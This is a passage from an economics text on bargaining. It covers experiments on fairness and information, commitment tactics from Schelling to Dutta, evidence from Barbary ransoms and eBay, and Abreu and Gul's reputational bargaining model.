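| $1.25 and $3.75 | 100 | 67 : 33 | 49 : 51 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60 | 61 : 39 | 51 : 49 |

Knowing the prizes moved the split by an average of 18 tickets in the third game and 10 in the fourth, but individual agreements varied considerably. When both players knew that the prizes were unequal, agreements clustered around 50:50, which gives equal chances of winning, and 75:25, which gives equal expected winnings.

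### The axiom that fails

These results contradict scale invariance. Theorists had seldom questioned this axiom, since it seemed to mean only that the units of utility are arbitrary. The more disputed axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, fit the data well. With equal prizes, limiting player 2 to at most 60 tickets hardly affected the division, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution predicts 62.5 tickets for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2.

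Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen had found the same pattern in 1975, with pairs who bargained face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar equally even though one player could receive at most 60 cents. Ten other pairs divided 60 chips, each worth one cent to the first player and two cents to the second. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that both earned 40 cents. If utility is linear in money, Nash's solution gives each player 30 chips.

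In the 1979 experiment, scale invariance seemed to hold when players knew only their own prizes, but they might have been dividing the tickets equally. To test this, Roth and Malouf ran games in which player 1 could get at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75, and player 1 had to give up two chips for each chip that player 2 gained. Nash's solution is 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2, assuming linear utility. Players who knew the value of only their own chips usually settled on 50 each, so the axiom failed here too. People seem to equalise whatever both of them can see, which is money if they know what the chips or tickets are worth to each other and the chips or tickets themselves if they don't.

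The axiom could still hold if players also care about each other's winnings. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides on these experiments, lists as one of the prediction's assumptions that players care only about their own. If people dislike unequal winnings, a player's tickets no longer measure that player's utility, so the experiment hasn't kept the feasible set fixed. A later experiment suggests that this can't be the whole explanation.

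### Which player's knowledge matters

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, independently varied whether each player knew the other's prize. One player always had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and both knew their own. In half of the conditions, both players learned from the instructions who knew what. In the rest, they learned only that their opponent might or might not know both prizes.

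The split depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew the other player's prize. If not, agreements clustered around 50:50, even when the $20 player knew both prizes. If the $5 player did know, a second cluster appeared at 80 tickets for the $5 player and 20 for the $20 player, which gives each expected winnings of $4. Crawford reports that the average moved more than halfway from 50:50 towards this division, so the $5 player received more than 65 tickets on average.

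Knowledge also affected whether the players agreed at all. The table shows the percentage of games that ended without agreement.

| Who knows both prizes | Players know who knows what (%) | Players don't know who knows what (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14 | 8 |
| Only the $20 player | 20 | 17 |
| Only the $5 player | 19 | 33 |
| Both players | 17 | 26 |

Disagreement was most common when only the $5 player knew both prizes and neither player knew what the other knew. Roth explains that a $20 player may doubt that the opponent's prize is only $5. The $5 player can't tell whether this doubt is real or a bargaining ploy, so may hold out too long.

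When players didn't know who knew what, the extra failures to agree cancelled out the $5 player's better terms. Suppose, for example, that the players agree to split the tickets 50:50 when neither knows the other's prize. If 8 per cent of games end without agreement, each player can expect 46 tickets. If the $5 player learns of the $20 prize and a third of games now end without agreement, that player needs 69 tickets per agreement to do as well as before. The $20 player would then expect only 21 tickets, 25 fewer than before.

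The players also used their knowledge strategically. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player usually refused to reveal the larger one. A $20 player who wanted equal winnings would have had no reason to hide it. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most settled for 50:50.

Crawford therefore treats fairness as a way for players to coordinate. As in Nash's demand game, many divisions can be equilibria, and players need a shared reason to expect one of them. They use the most relevant idea of equality that both have enough information to apply, starting with equal money, then equal tickets, then equal chips.

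Roth, Malouf and Keith Murnighan had tested another explanation in 1981, that players who know both prizes might divide the tickets differently because they have more arguments to make. The experimenters described the prizes in chips and told players how many chips the other could win, but not what those chips were worth. Players could make the same arguments about chips that others had made about money, but they still divided the tickets about equally, however unequal the numbers of chips. The familiar meaning of money seems to matter, not just the number of possible arguments.

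Roth and Schoumaker tested whether expectations alone could sustain different divisions. Players with prizes of $10 and $40 first played 15 games against a computer, which they believed was another person. The computer accustomed one group to an 80:20 division in favour of the $10 player and another to a 50:50 division. They then played ten games against real members of their own group, who could see their recent record. Groups with different expectations reached different divisions, although the prizes and rules were the same.

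### Not knowing the size of the surplus

In these experiments, players always knew how many tickets they were dividing. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* examines what happens in an ultimatum game between a buyer and a seller when one side doesn't know how much money there is. Without knowing the total, a player can't tell whether an offer is a generous share of a small sum or a stingy share of a large one. The average gap between the buyer's and the seller's shares was 10 percentage points when both knew the amount, and about 20 points when either side didn't. Refused offers count as having no gap, so these averages depend on both how players split the money and how often they agreed.

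More information doesn't always produce more agreements. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) studied laboratory negotiations over several issues at once. Better-informed players agreed more often when there was little to gain, but information could also backfire by encouraging them to take more risks. As long as players could make deals on bundles of issues, they often traded the right set without knowing everything about each one.

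### A test of the Coase conjecture

The Coase conjecture predicts that a party making repeated offers will soon have to offer terms that even its toughest possible opponent would accept. In *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, Fanning and Kloosterman (2017) applied this idea to how much people care about fairness, which is private information they bring to the laboratory.

Suppose some responders refuse any division that gives them less money than the proposer gets. A proposer whose low offer is refused will think it more likely that the responder is one of these people, and will raise the offer. Responders who care only about money can therefore gain by refusing low offers too. If delay reduces the value of a deal only slightly, the proposer should offer a nearly equal split of the money from the start, even when few responders really insist on one.

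Fanning and Kloosterman recruited 236 students at the University of Virginia. One player made all the offers to divide 100 chips, and each refusal reduced the chips' value by 5 per cent. The game had no last round. In each round, responders stated the smallest offer they would accept instead of answering yes or no. For comparison, other students played an ultimatum game.

When chips are worth the same to both players, people offer close to half even in an ultimatum game, so repeated offers can do little to improve the responder's terms. The experimenters therefore added games in which each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer. In those games, the responder needs 75 chips for both players to earn the same amount of money. The table gives averages for the second half of the sessions, where one unit of money is the value of a chip to the responder.

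| Chips worth three times as much to the proposer | Ultimatum game | No last round |
|---|---|---|
| First offer to the responder (chips) | 55.3 | 69.7 |
| Smallest offer the responder would accept at first (chips) | 36.1 | 71.6 |
| Responder's earnings | 46.6 | 70.7 |
| Proposer's earnings | 99.8 | 72.0 |
| Share of the chips' value preserved (%) | 80 | 95 |

When further offers were possible, the proposer's first offer gave the responder 14 more chips than in the ultimatum game, and the proposer earned 28 per cent less. In the ultimatum game, pairs lost a fifth of the value by failing to agree. With no last round, every pair eventually agreed, and delay destroyed only 5 per cent of the value. The evidence for this gain in efficiency is weaker than the evidence for the change in earnings, because the gain was significant in most comparisons of session averages but not in comparisons of individual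 pairs.

Refusing a low first offer usually left the responder better off. After a refusal, the average offer rose from 64.1 chips to 69.4, an 8 per cent increase that more than offset the 5 per cent loss. Proposers had to learn this, and their average first offer rose from 46.6 chips in the first game to 70.9 in the tenth.

When chips had equal value, the average first offer was about the same in both games. But responders in the game with no last round demanded at least 46.2 chips on average, compared with 27.8 in the ultimatum game. They seem to have understood that a better offer would follow.

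Most earlier experiments had found the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. They gave the buyer a private value for a good, as in the standard theory, and sellers often opened with higher prices when more rounds remained or waiting cost less. Fanning and Kloosterman suggest that sellers' own concern for fairness interfered. A seller may dislike selling cheaply to a buyer who values the good highly, and so may be slow to cut the price. Other sellers can then profit by doing the same.

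Their own experiment is good evidence that repeated offers help the responder. It is less direct evidence about private information, because the experimenters had no way to inform proposers how much each responder cared about fairness, so they couldn't test whether knowing this changed the result. Many responders also held out for an exactly equal split when a slightly lower offer would have paid them just as well, which suggests they were following a rule of thumb more than calculating.

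Fanning and Kloosterman think the same reasoning may explain some wage negotiations on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson found that when several workers did the same job in the same place, those on lower pay often renegotiated, and those who did got exactly the best-paid worker's wage. Workers in different places, who were less able to learn each other's pay, did not renegotiate.

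### Ransoms in Algiers

When a buyer's value is private, theory predicts that buyers who hold out longer pay less. Early studies of strikes similarly looked for whether longer disputes end in lower wages. David Card found almost no relationship in Canadian contracts from 1964 to 1985. Sheena McConnell found one in American contracts from 1970 to 1981, but the result depended on the statistical method.

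Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy (2016), in *Pirates of the Mediterranean*, found clearer evidence in the ransoms of captives taken by Barbary pirates. Spanish negotiators, mostly from two Catholic religious orders, travelled to Algiers to buy captives back from their owners. Notaries recorded each ransom. The study covers 22 missions and 4,680 captives between 1575 and 1692.

The Spanish had private information because families often sent money for a particular captive, and the captives' owners didn't know how much. Surviving instructions told negotiators to delay and "pretend to not be interested" in the captives they most wanted. But the owners learned something about the families' means by questioning other captives and examining people's possessions. Among captives with a recorded family contribution, a 1 per cent larger contribution was associated with a ransom about 0.5 per cent higher.

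Captives who had waited a year longer cost about 1 per cent less to ransom. This comparison could exaggerate the effect of delay if the Spanish left less valuable captives until later, or hide it if owners who overestimated a captive's value held out longer and still received a higher price.

Ambrus and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument, something that lengthened captivity but affected the ransom in no other way. They used the distance from a captive's home to the nearest of five cities: the ports of Alicante, Cartagena and Valencia, and the negotiators' bases in Madrid and Seville. News of a capture took longer to reach a distant family, and the family's money took longer to reach the negotiators. An owner in Algiers could not easily tell this kind of delay from deliberate waiting.

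By this method, an extra year in captivity reduced the ransom by about 7 to 8 per cent in the full sample. Estimates for captives from mainland Castile ranged from 7.5 to 16 per cent but were less precise. Missions came about every three years, so at 7 per cent a year, waiting for the next one would cut a captive's ransom by roughly a fifth. Ageing explains little of the reduction, since captives who were a year older when captured cost only about 1 per cent less.

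The main weakness is that distance might have affected the price in other ways. Captives from far away were less likely to have money from their families, which could have lowered their ransoms. However, the researchers found a similar result among captives who did have family money, after controlling for the amount. Distant families that sent money also sent no less than nearby ones. Hardship in captivity could also have reduced a captive's value, although historical sources suggest that owners usually protected captives they hoped to ransom.

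These results concern only the price. The records include only captives whom the Spanish eventually ransomed, so they can't show how often private information prevented a deal. To estimate the total loss, Ambrus and colleagues fitted a model in which owners lower their price after each refusal. They then used it to simulate two other ways of selling.

| Method of sale | Owners' share of the possible gain (%) | Spanish share (%) | Lost (%) |
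|---|---|---|---|
| One captive at a time, with repeated offers | 31.5 | 54.3 | 14.2 |
| Groups of ten, with repeated offers | 43.4 | 47.0 | 9.6 |
| One captive at a time, with a single final offer | 45.1 | 36.3 | 18.6 |

The second row roughly shows how much the buyers' private information was worth. High and low values partly cancel out in a group of ten, so owners could have estimated the group's worth to the Spanish more accurately. The owners' share would have risen by 12 points, and the loss would have fallen by about a third. A single final offer would have brought the owners slightly more but wasted more of the gain, because some captives would never have gone home.

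The figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that every captive is worth more to the Spanish than to the owner and that, with repeated offers, every captive is eventually ransomed. The 14.2 per cent loss therefore comes entirely from delay. If some negotiations failed for good, the actual loss was larger.

### Slow replies on eBay

Buyers and sellers on eBay both have private information, and researchers can observe failed negotiations as well as successful ones. Fong and Waisman (2025) used 7.5 million counteroffers by sellers and 1.9 million by buyers to study how a slow counteroffer affects the result in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*.

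A seller might take longer over an unusual item or a low offer, so comparing fast and slow replies directly could be misleading. To avoid this problem, Fong and Waisman used how long the same person took to reply in an earlier negotiation, with a different opponent and over a different item. Someone who has recently spent little time online, for example, is likely to reply slowly again for reasons unrelated to the current item. This method excludes people in their first negotiation.

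Sellers took 5.4 hours on average to make a counteroffer. Fong and Waisman's estimates imply that doubling this delay would reduce the chance of a sale to the waiting buyer by about 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 30 per cent, and raise the price by only about $0.51 when a sale did take place. They report the effects of a doubling as 1.3 points (4.4 per cent) and $0.74, but these figures correspond to one unit on a natural logarithmic scale, which is slightly more than a doubling. Buyers who had waited longer were less likely to make another offer and more likely to give up.

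A slow reply therefore looks like a poor way to get a better price. On these averages, the higher price makes up for the lost sales only if the seller gains less than about $16 by selling to this buyer instead of keeping the item. That may be true for some sellers, since they can still sell to someone else.

Slow buyers, by contrast, made sellers more likely to accept the buyer's offer and less likely to counter it, but also slightly more likely to decline. Overall, the researchers found no significant effect on either the chance of a sale or the price.

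The ransom study, by contrast, found that delay did lower the price buyers paid. The length of the delays may explain the difference. Leaving a captive for a year shows that the Spanish were not desperate to free that person, but waiting a few hours for a used camera shows little about a buyer because the wait is hardly a burden. An eBay seller also has less reason to read a short silence as a sign that the buyer places a low value on the item, because the buyer may be asleep or at work.

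Fong and Waisman find some signs that delay conveys information. Sellers who replied slowly tended to value their items more, and buyers who replied slowly tended to value them less, judging by their offers relative to the prices of similar goods. Cramton's model of waiting predicts this pattern. But a slow reply could also reveal patience, or a buyer could lose interest while waiting, and the data can't separate these explanations. In a 2001 laboratory experiment by Joydeep Srivastava, players did not draw the conclusions from delay that the signalling models predict.

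## Committing to a demand in advance

If a player vows to refuse anything under 70 units but would actually accept 60, the vow is an empty threat. The vow can work if the player first gives itself a reason to keep it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that such steps often decide a negotiation. Many divisions are better for both players than no agreement, so each can hope that the other will give way. A player that binds itself first, and can prove it, leaves the other to choose between a poor deal and no deal.

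In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller's minimum price is $16,000 or lower. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person to forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. The seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained by giving up the freedom to pay more, which is why Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength".

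The seller could have done the same with a price of $19,000, so it matters who commits first. If the two bargain by letter, both may sign binding commitments before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. A player known to be out of reach has an advantage, because the other side can't prevent that player's commitment by announcing its own first.

Enforceable bets are rare, but Schelling describes several more familiar ways to commit:

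- Stirring up one's own side: union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2. The tactic works if managers can see that the officials would lose their posts, or control of the members, by giving in.
- Sending a delegate with limited authority: a company's agent may pay up to $16,000, and the directors who set the limit can't meet again for months. The seller has to know about the limit and believe that nobody can change it in time.
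- Pledging in public: a government announces a demand and rouses public opinion against any concession. The public has to learn both the demand and the final terms, so secret talks defeat this tactic.
- Linking negotiations: a union that bargains with many firms can point out that a concession to one would weaken its position with the rest. A firm that deals only with that union has no such argument.

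In each case, the commitment works only if the other side learns of it before making its own, and if the side that made it would lose something by backing out. The demand must also leave the other side better off than it would be with no deal.

### Two commitments at once

In Nash's demand game, described earlier, both players commit to their demands at the same time, and any two demands that add up to 100 form an equilibrium. The power to commit therefore does not by itself determine the split, as Binmore and colleagues point out.

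Nash's remedy was to make the players slightly unsure of the total. To put that argument in symbols, let P be the probability that the demands x₁ and x₂ fit within it. Player 1 chooses x₁ to maximise x₁ × P. If P′ is the rate at which P falls as the total demanded rises, the best demand is

x₁ = P / P′

Player 2's condition has the same right-hand side, so the demands must be equal. With curved utilities, the corresponding condition is that one more unit would raise each player's utility by the same percentage, which is also the condition for maximizing the Nash product.

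Suppose the total is normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 1. Each player then demands 48.8, and the demands together exceed the total less than 1 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 10, each player demands 44.1, but the demands exceed the total 12 per cent of the time. The players reach the Nash solution without waste only when uncertainty about the total is negligible.

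### Threats that choose the disagreement point

Nash's 1953 model also has an earlier stage, in which each player commits to a threat that it must carry out if they fail to agree. Together the threats determine the disagreement point. When the players divide 100 units and count utility in money, player 1 receives

50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

so player 1 wants a threat that makes d₁ − d₂ as large as possible, and player 2 wants the opposite.

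Suppose player 1 can threaten an action that would make player 1 lose 10 units and player 2 lose 30. Player 2 can threaten one that would make player 1 lose 30 units and player 2 lose 20.

| Who makes a threat | Disagreement payoffs | Division of the 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 50 : 50 |
| Player 1 | −10 and −30 | 60 : 40 |
| Player 2 | −30 and −20 | 45 : 55 |
| Both | −40 and −50 | 55 : 45 |

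Each player does better by making its threat, whatever the other does. They settle on 55:45 and carry out neither threat.

In this game a threat helps only if it would hurt the other player more than the player who makes it. Schelling disagreed, and gave the example of a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one. Schelling's driver has attached the threat to a fixed demand, so the other driver compares only what they would lose by yielding with what they would lose in a crash. Nash's players still bargain after making their threats, and a player whose own threat would hurt them badly is also eager to avoid carrying it out.

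Schelling also criticised Nash's assumption that players can bind themselves to stop negotiating, according to Topi Miettinen's survey of commitment tactics in the book edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman.

### Commitments that may not hold

Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's argument into a formal model in 1982. Both players first try to commit to a demand, then each decides whether to back down. The penalty for backing down is random, and is sometimes so high that the player can't accept any deal the other could offer.

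A simplified version shows how rational players can fail to agree. Two players are dividing 100 units of money, and each either stays flexible or tries to commit to demanding 80. An attempt succeeds with probability one half; if it fails, the player can back down at no cost. If neither player is committed, they divide the money equally. If only one is committed, that player gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both are committed, they get nothing.

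| | Player 2 stays flexible | Player 2 tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays flexible | 50 and 50 | 35 and 65 |
| Player 1 tries to commit | 65 and 35 | 37.5 and 37.5 |

Each player does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try, and a quarter of negotiations fail. Both would be better off if neither could commit.

If attempts to commit held 70 per cent of the time, a player whose opponent was trying to commit would do better to stay flexible, because a clash would be too likely. One player could then commit while the other gave way, and they would always agree. Similarly, in Crawford's full model, incompatible demands are the only equilibrium when commitments are unlikely to become irrevocable, but players can reach efficient agreements when commitments are likely enough to hold.

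Ellingsen and Miettinen found in 2008 that even this escape disappears if the players choose their own demands and trying to commit has a small cost. Suppose again that two flexible players would split equally.

1. Committing to 50 or less is pointless. A flexible player can get at least as much and saves the cost.
2. Any two demands above 50 clash, so a player who asks for more than 50 may as well ask for all 100.
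3. Against an opponent who is either flexible or demands everything, trying to commit to 100 is better than staying flexible. If the opponent's attempt holds, the player gets nothing either way. If it doesn't, the player has a chance of getting everything.

So both players try to commit to 100. If each attempt holds with probability q, the negotiation fails with probability q². That is 25 per cent when q is 0.5 and 81 per cent when q is 0.9.

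This result depends heavily on the timing. As Miettinen recounts, later models by Duozhe Li and by Bobby Chung and Daniel Wood let the second player see the first player's attempt before deciding whether to make one. The first player then has a reason to leave the second player something to lose. If attempts hold with probability 0.8, leaving 12.5 units is enough to deter the second player from trying to commit. An attempt to claim all 100 would gain it 8 units on average from the cases in which only its own attempt holds, but would lose it 8 from clashes. The first player commits to 87.5, the second stays flexible, and they always agree.

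Commitments also do less damage if they wear off. In a 2014 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, deadlocked players can resume bargaining once a commitment lapses, so they lose time instead of the whole sum. Miettinen and Christoph Vanberg found that with three or more parties, aggressive commitments can cause unavoidable delay when everyone must agree, but not under majority rule, because a proposer can leave out the party with the most extreme demand.

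### When a longer retreat costs more

In these models a player is either bound to a demand or free to drop it. But a union leader who has promised members $2 an hour would probably survive a settlement of $1.95 and not one of $1.60. In Muthoo's 1996 model of partial commitment, the penalty for backing down grows with the gap between the demand and the settlement.

Suppose each player announces a demand, and the players then settle according to Nash's symmetric solution. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. A player who accepts less than they demanded loses k units for each unit of the shortfall. Moving one unit of the settlement towards such a player is therefore worth 1 + k to them, because they gain the unit and avoid losing k.

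Let the demands add up to exactly 100. If player 1 asks for slightly more, someone has to retreat. The settlement moves towards player 1 if one more unit is a larger percentage gain for player 1 than it is a loss for player 2, that is, if

(1 + k₁)/x₁ > (1 + k₂)/x₂

Player 1 can then raise its demand and get what it asks for. If the inequality runs the other way, player 2 can do so. Neither can gain only when the two sides are equal, which gives

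x₁ = 100 × (1 + k₁) / (2 + k₁ + k₂)

With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, player 1 receives 60 units. If both players had demanded 50, player 1 could have raised its demand to 54 and received all 54 units. But if player 1 raises its demand from 60 to 66 while player 2 still demands 40, they settle on 62 for player 1. Player 1 then loses 8 units for retreating by 4 and is left with 54.

The outcome is an asymmetric Nash solution in which player 1's weight is (1 + k₁)/(2 + k₁ + k₂). The player who would lose more by backing down gets more, and in equilibrium neither player backs down or incurs a penalty. If the penalties for backing down are equal, the split is 50:50. Muthoo gives the example of a territorial dispute between a government that is not democratically elected and a minority government in a strong democracy. The minority government would lose more by breaking a public promise, so it can expect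 the better settlement.

This calculation uses Nash's solution to determine what happens after the players make their demands. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) does not use that solution. In each round of its model, both players announce demands. If these are incompatible, each player either sticks to their demand or accepts the other's offer and loses k times the gap between the demands. If both stick, they make new demands one period later.

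Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.9, k₁ is 20 and k₂ is 10, and they expect to agree on 90:10 in every round. Player 2 now asks for e units more.

- Player 1 can concede, which leaves 90 − 21e, or wait for 90 next period, worth 81 now. It concedes if e is below 0.43.
- Player 2 can withdraw the extra demand, which leaves 10 − 10e, or wait for 10, worth 9 now. It prefers to stick if e is above 0.1.

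Player 1 has more to lose from delay, so player 2 can force it to give in by asking for 0.3 units more. The 90:10 division therefore can't last. The same test rules out any division that gives player 1 more than 67.7 units, and the corresponding test for player 1 rules out any that gives it less than 64.5.

The table compares the two models for equally patient players when the penalty per unit of retreat is always twice as large for player 1 as for player 2. Dutta's figures assume that players never settle on a plan if another equilibrium would be better for both.

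| k₁ and k₂ | Player 1 receives in Muthoo's model | Player 1 receives in Dutta's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 to 75.0 |
| 20 and 10 | 65.6 | 64.5 to 67.7 |
| 200 and 100 | 66.6 | 66.4 to 66.8 |

As the costs grow, both models approach 66.7:33.3. Patience helps as well in Dutta's model. In the limit, the ratio of player 1's amount to player 2's is

(k₁/k₂) × (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁)

The two models differ when an agreement is worth more to one player than to the other. Dutta takes an example from Kalai in which players divide 100 chips that are worth three dollars each to player 1 and one dollar each to player 2. If both players face the same penalty for each chip they retreat, Dutta's limit gives player 1 only 25 chips, so that each player earns $75. Nash's solution gives each player 50 chips. Player 1 loses more from a period's delay because the chips are worth more to it, but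 its penalty for backing down is no higher. Many of Roth and Malouf's players also chose Dutta's equal-money division, although probably more because of fairness than because of the penalty for retreating.

### Measuring what commitment gains

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena bargain in pairs over €12 in each of 16 rounds, each time with a new opponent. One player made a single offer. If the responder refused it, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing, so the surplus from agreeing was €10. In some sessions, responders could first bind themselves publicly to a minimum they would accept. A responder who cared only about money should then have demanded €10, the whole surplus.

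Responders who could commit demanded €6.45 on average, or 54 per cent of the money, and none demanded €10. Responders in ordinary ultimatum games are usually offered about 40 per cent, so the power to commit seems to help them, though the €2 fallback makes the comparison rough. Proposers in the ordinary version of the game, who had the same strategic advantage, used it much more aggressively.

In another treatment, both players could commit at the same time. Proposers had nothing to gain from committing, because they could wait and match their offer to the responder's minimum, but many committed to an equal split anyway. Although the two commitments could clash, players in the later rounds realised almost all of the surplus in both commitment treatments. In the ordinary game, refusals continued to waste a good deal of it. A visible minimum saves the proposer from guessing what the responder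 will accept. Chlaß and Miettinen also suggest that players reward opponents who refrain from claiming more than half.

Bargainers can also commit themselves by using delegates. In a 2001 experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy, which Miettinen's survey describes, one party to an ultimatum game could send a delegate whose pay depended on the result. The party that sent the delegate earned more when the other side could see the delegate's contract. Delegation also made the split more equal when the contract was hidden, which the theory does not predict.

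The evidence on whether commitments cause negotiations to fail is mixed. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, tested a theory that a commitment by one side makes agreement less likely when two parties negotiate over a public good and each has private information about its costs. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for motives other than money. By contrast, S. E. Giwa's 2010 doctoral thesis reports results that support Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction of conflict.

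Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly looked at how long disputes last. If disputes continue until a commitment happens to lapse, a strike that has lasted a month should be as likely to end tomorrow as one that began yesterday. Models with private information usually predict that the chance of settlement rises with time. Nicholas Kiefer found that it stayed constant in American labour disputes, and Daniel Kessler found that it stayed constant or fell in injury claims after car accidents. But Paul Fenn and Neil Rickman found that it rose in British health insurance claims. None of these studies observed the commitments, and a constant chance of settlement could have other causes.

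### Whether real commitments bind

Schelling doubted that people can often commit themselves, and he describes several ways to undo a commitment. For example, the seller of the house could offer the person who took the buyer's bet a small sum to cancel it. If that person refuses, the seller can threaten to sell for $16,000, which would keep the buyer within the terms of the bet and leave the third person with nothing.

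An opponent can also offer a committed bargainer a way to retreat without appearing to. A firm might replace part of a wage rise with benefits that are hard to convert into an hourly rate. Schelling also thought that a principle makes a firmer commitment than a number, because a scale of numbers has few natural places to stop. A union can hardly insist on $2.07½ unless a principle supports that figure, such as keeping wages in line with the cost of living.

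Governments also find ways to back out of such commitments. Dutta cites negotiations between Canada and the United States in the 1980s over the waters of the Canadian Arctic archipelago. Canada's public claim to sovereignty at first left its negotiators little room to compromise. In a later round they avoided the question of sovereignty, which amounted to backing down from the earlier demand.

People don't always bind themselves firmly even when they can. *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023) reports an experiment in which responders chose both a minimum offer and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Fewer than 40 per cent chose a penalty high enough to make the commitment fully credible, although proposers tended to offer more to those who did.

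These are good reasons to doubt that a player can often take almost everything by committing first. But even a breakable commitment can change the split. In the version of Muthoo's model above, if player 1 faces a penalty of a fifth of a unit for each unit it concedes, and player 2 faces none, player 1 receives 54.5 units instead of 50. If player 1's penalty is a full unit for each unit conceded, it receives 66.7.

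A delegate may plausibly lose pay or a job by giving in, and a negotiator may lose face. In 2007, Michael Tomz found evidence of political costs in experiments within public opinion surveys. The other side will find it harder to know how large these costs are, and a player may exaggerate them or pretend to be unable to yield at all.

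## Gaining from a reputation for never yielding

A player who falsely claims to be unable to yield gains nothing unless the other side thinks the claim might be true. Abreu and Gul (2000) model bargaining under this doubt in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Each player is probably flexible, caring only about money and time, but may be an obstinate type. An obstinate type always makes the same demand, accepts that amount or more, and refuses anything less. Neither player can see the other's type, so a flexible player can imitate an obstinate one and hope the opponent gives way.

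### Why a compromise offer amounts to giving in

Suppose both players demand 60 of the 100 units. If player 2 then proposes an even split, player 1 learns that player 2 is flexible, because an obstinate player would never make that offer. Player 1 hasn't revealed whether it is obstinate, so it can go on demanding 60. In 1991 Roger Myerson proved that if offers are frequent, a player who has revealed that it is flexible gives in almost at once, even if the other player is very unlikely to be obstinate.

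Player 2 refuses 40 units only if it expects player 1 to soften soon. Each time player 1 fails to soften, player 2 becomes more confident that it faces an obstinate type, so there must be a latest date by which player 2 accepts. Just before that date, a flexible player 1 would not soften, because it is about to get 60. Player 2 therefore gains nothing by holding out until then and accepts a little earlier. The same argument applies to that earlier date, and so on back to the start. This is the reasoning behind the Coase conjecture, with an obstinate type in place of the buyer with the lowest value.

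Each player is left with two choices: keep demanding 60, or accept 40. Economists call such a contest a war of attrition.

### How fast the players yield

Let a₁ and a₂ be the players' demands as fractions of the total, and r₁ and r₂ their discount rates. If player 2 yields now, it gets 1 − a₁. If it waits for a short time t, it loses about r₂(1 − a₁)t in interest on that amount. But if player 1 yields in the meantime, player 2 gets a₂ instead of 1 − a₁, a gain of a₁ + a₂ − 1.

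If player 1 yields at a rate λ₁, the chance that it does so in this short time is about λ₁t. A flexible player 2 yields at an unpredictable moment only if it is indifferent between yielding and waiting, so

r₂(1 − a₁) = λ₁(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

and therefore

λ₁ = r₂(1 − a₁) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1)

Player 2's rate, λ₂, has the same form with the players swapped. Player 1's rate depends on player 2's impatience because player 1 has to yield just often enough to make waiting worthwhile for player 2.

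Suppose both players demand 60 and have a discount rate of 0.1 a year. Each loses 4 units a year by waiting, and gets 20 units more by outlasting the other than by yielding. Each therefore yields at a rate of 4/20 = 0.2 a year.

### What a better reputation is worth

Suppose that player 1 is obstinate with probability 0.10 and player 2 with probability 0.05. Only flexible players yield, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. At a rate of 0.2, player 1 would be certain to be obstinate after 11.5 years without agreement, and player 2 after 15.0.

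In equilibrium, the two players must become certain of each other's obstinacy at the same moment. Suppose player 2 became certain first. A flexible player 2 would then gain nothing by waiting and would yield at once. But a flexible player 1 would have foreseen this and would not have yielded shortly before, so player 2 could not have been certain that player 1 was obstinate.

Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, compare this to a race in which the slower player needs a head start. Player 2 gets one by sometimes yielding immediately. If it does this with probability q, then when it doesn't yield, the probability that it is obstinate rises from 0.05 to 0.05/(1 − q). This must equal player 1's 0.10, so q is one half.

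A flexible player 1 therefore expects ½ × 60 + ½ × 40 = 50 units. The second term is 40 because, after the first moment, player 1 is indifferent between waiting and accepting 40. A flexible player 2 expects 40.

If both players had been obstinate with probability 0.10, neither would have yielded at the start and each would have expected 40. So player 1's better reputation is worth 10 units. The whole gain comes from settling sooner, since player 2 expects 40 in both cases.

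The payoffs of 50 and 40 fall 10 units short of the total, and almost all of that loss comes from delay. When player 2 doesn't yield at the start, an agreement takes about 2.4 years on average. The chance that both players are obstinate and never agree is only one in 200.

A larger demand can weaken the player who makes it, because the other side then has less to lose by waiting. The player making the demand therefore yields more slowly and takes longer to build a reputation. In the table, player 2 always demands 60, and the probabilities of obstinacy stay at 0.10 and 0.05.

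| Player 1's demand | Chance that a player yields at the start | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Player 2: 61% | 49.2 | 45.0 |
| 60 | Player 2: 50% | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 65 | Player 2: 31% | 47.6 | 35.0 |
| 70 | Player 1: 5% | 40.0 | 31.6 |

The full model has several obstinate types with different demands, and a flexible player chooses which to imitate. The more often flexible players make a particular demand, the less it suggests obstinacy, so they may have to vary their demands. Abreu and Gul prove that all equilibria lead to the same distribution of outcomes.

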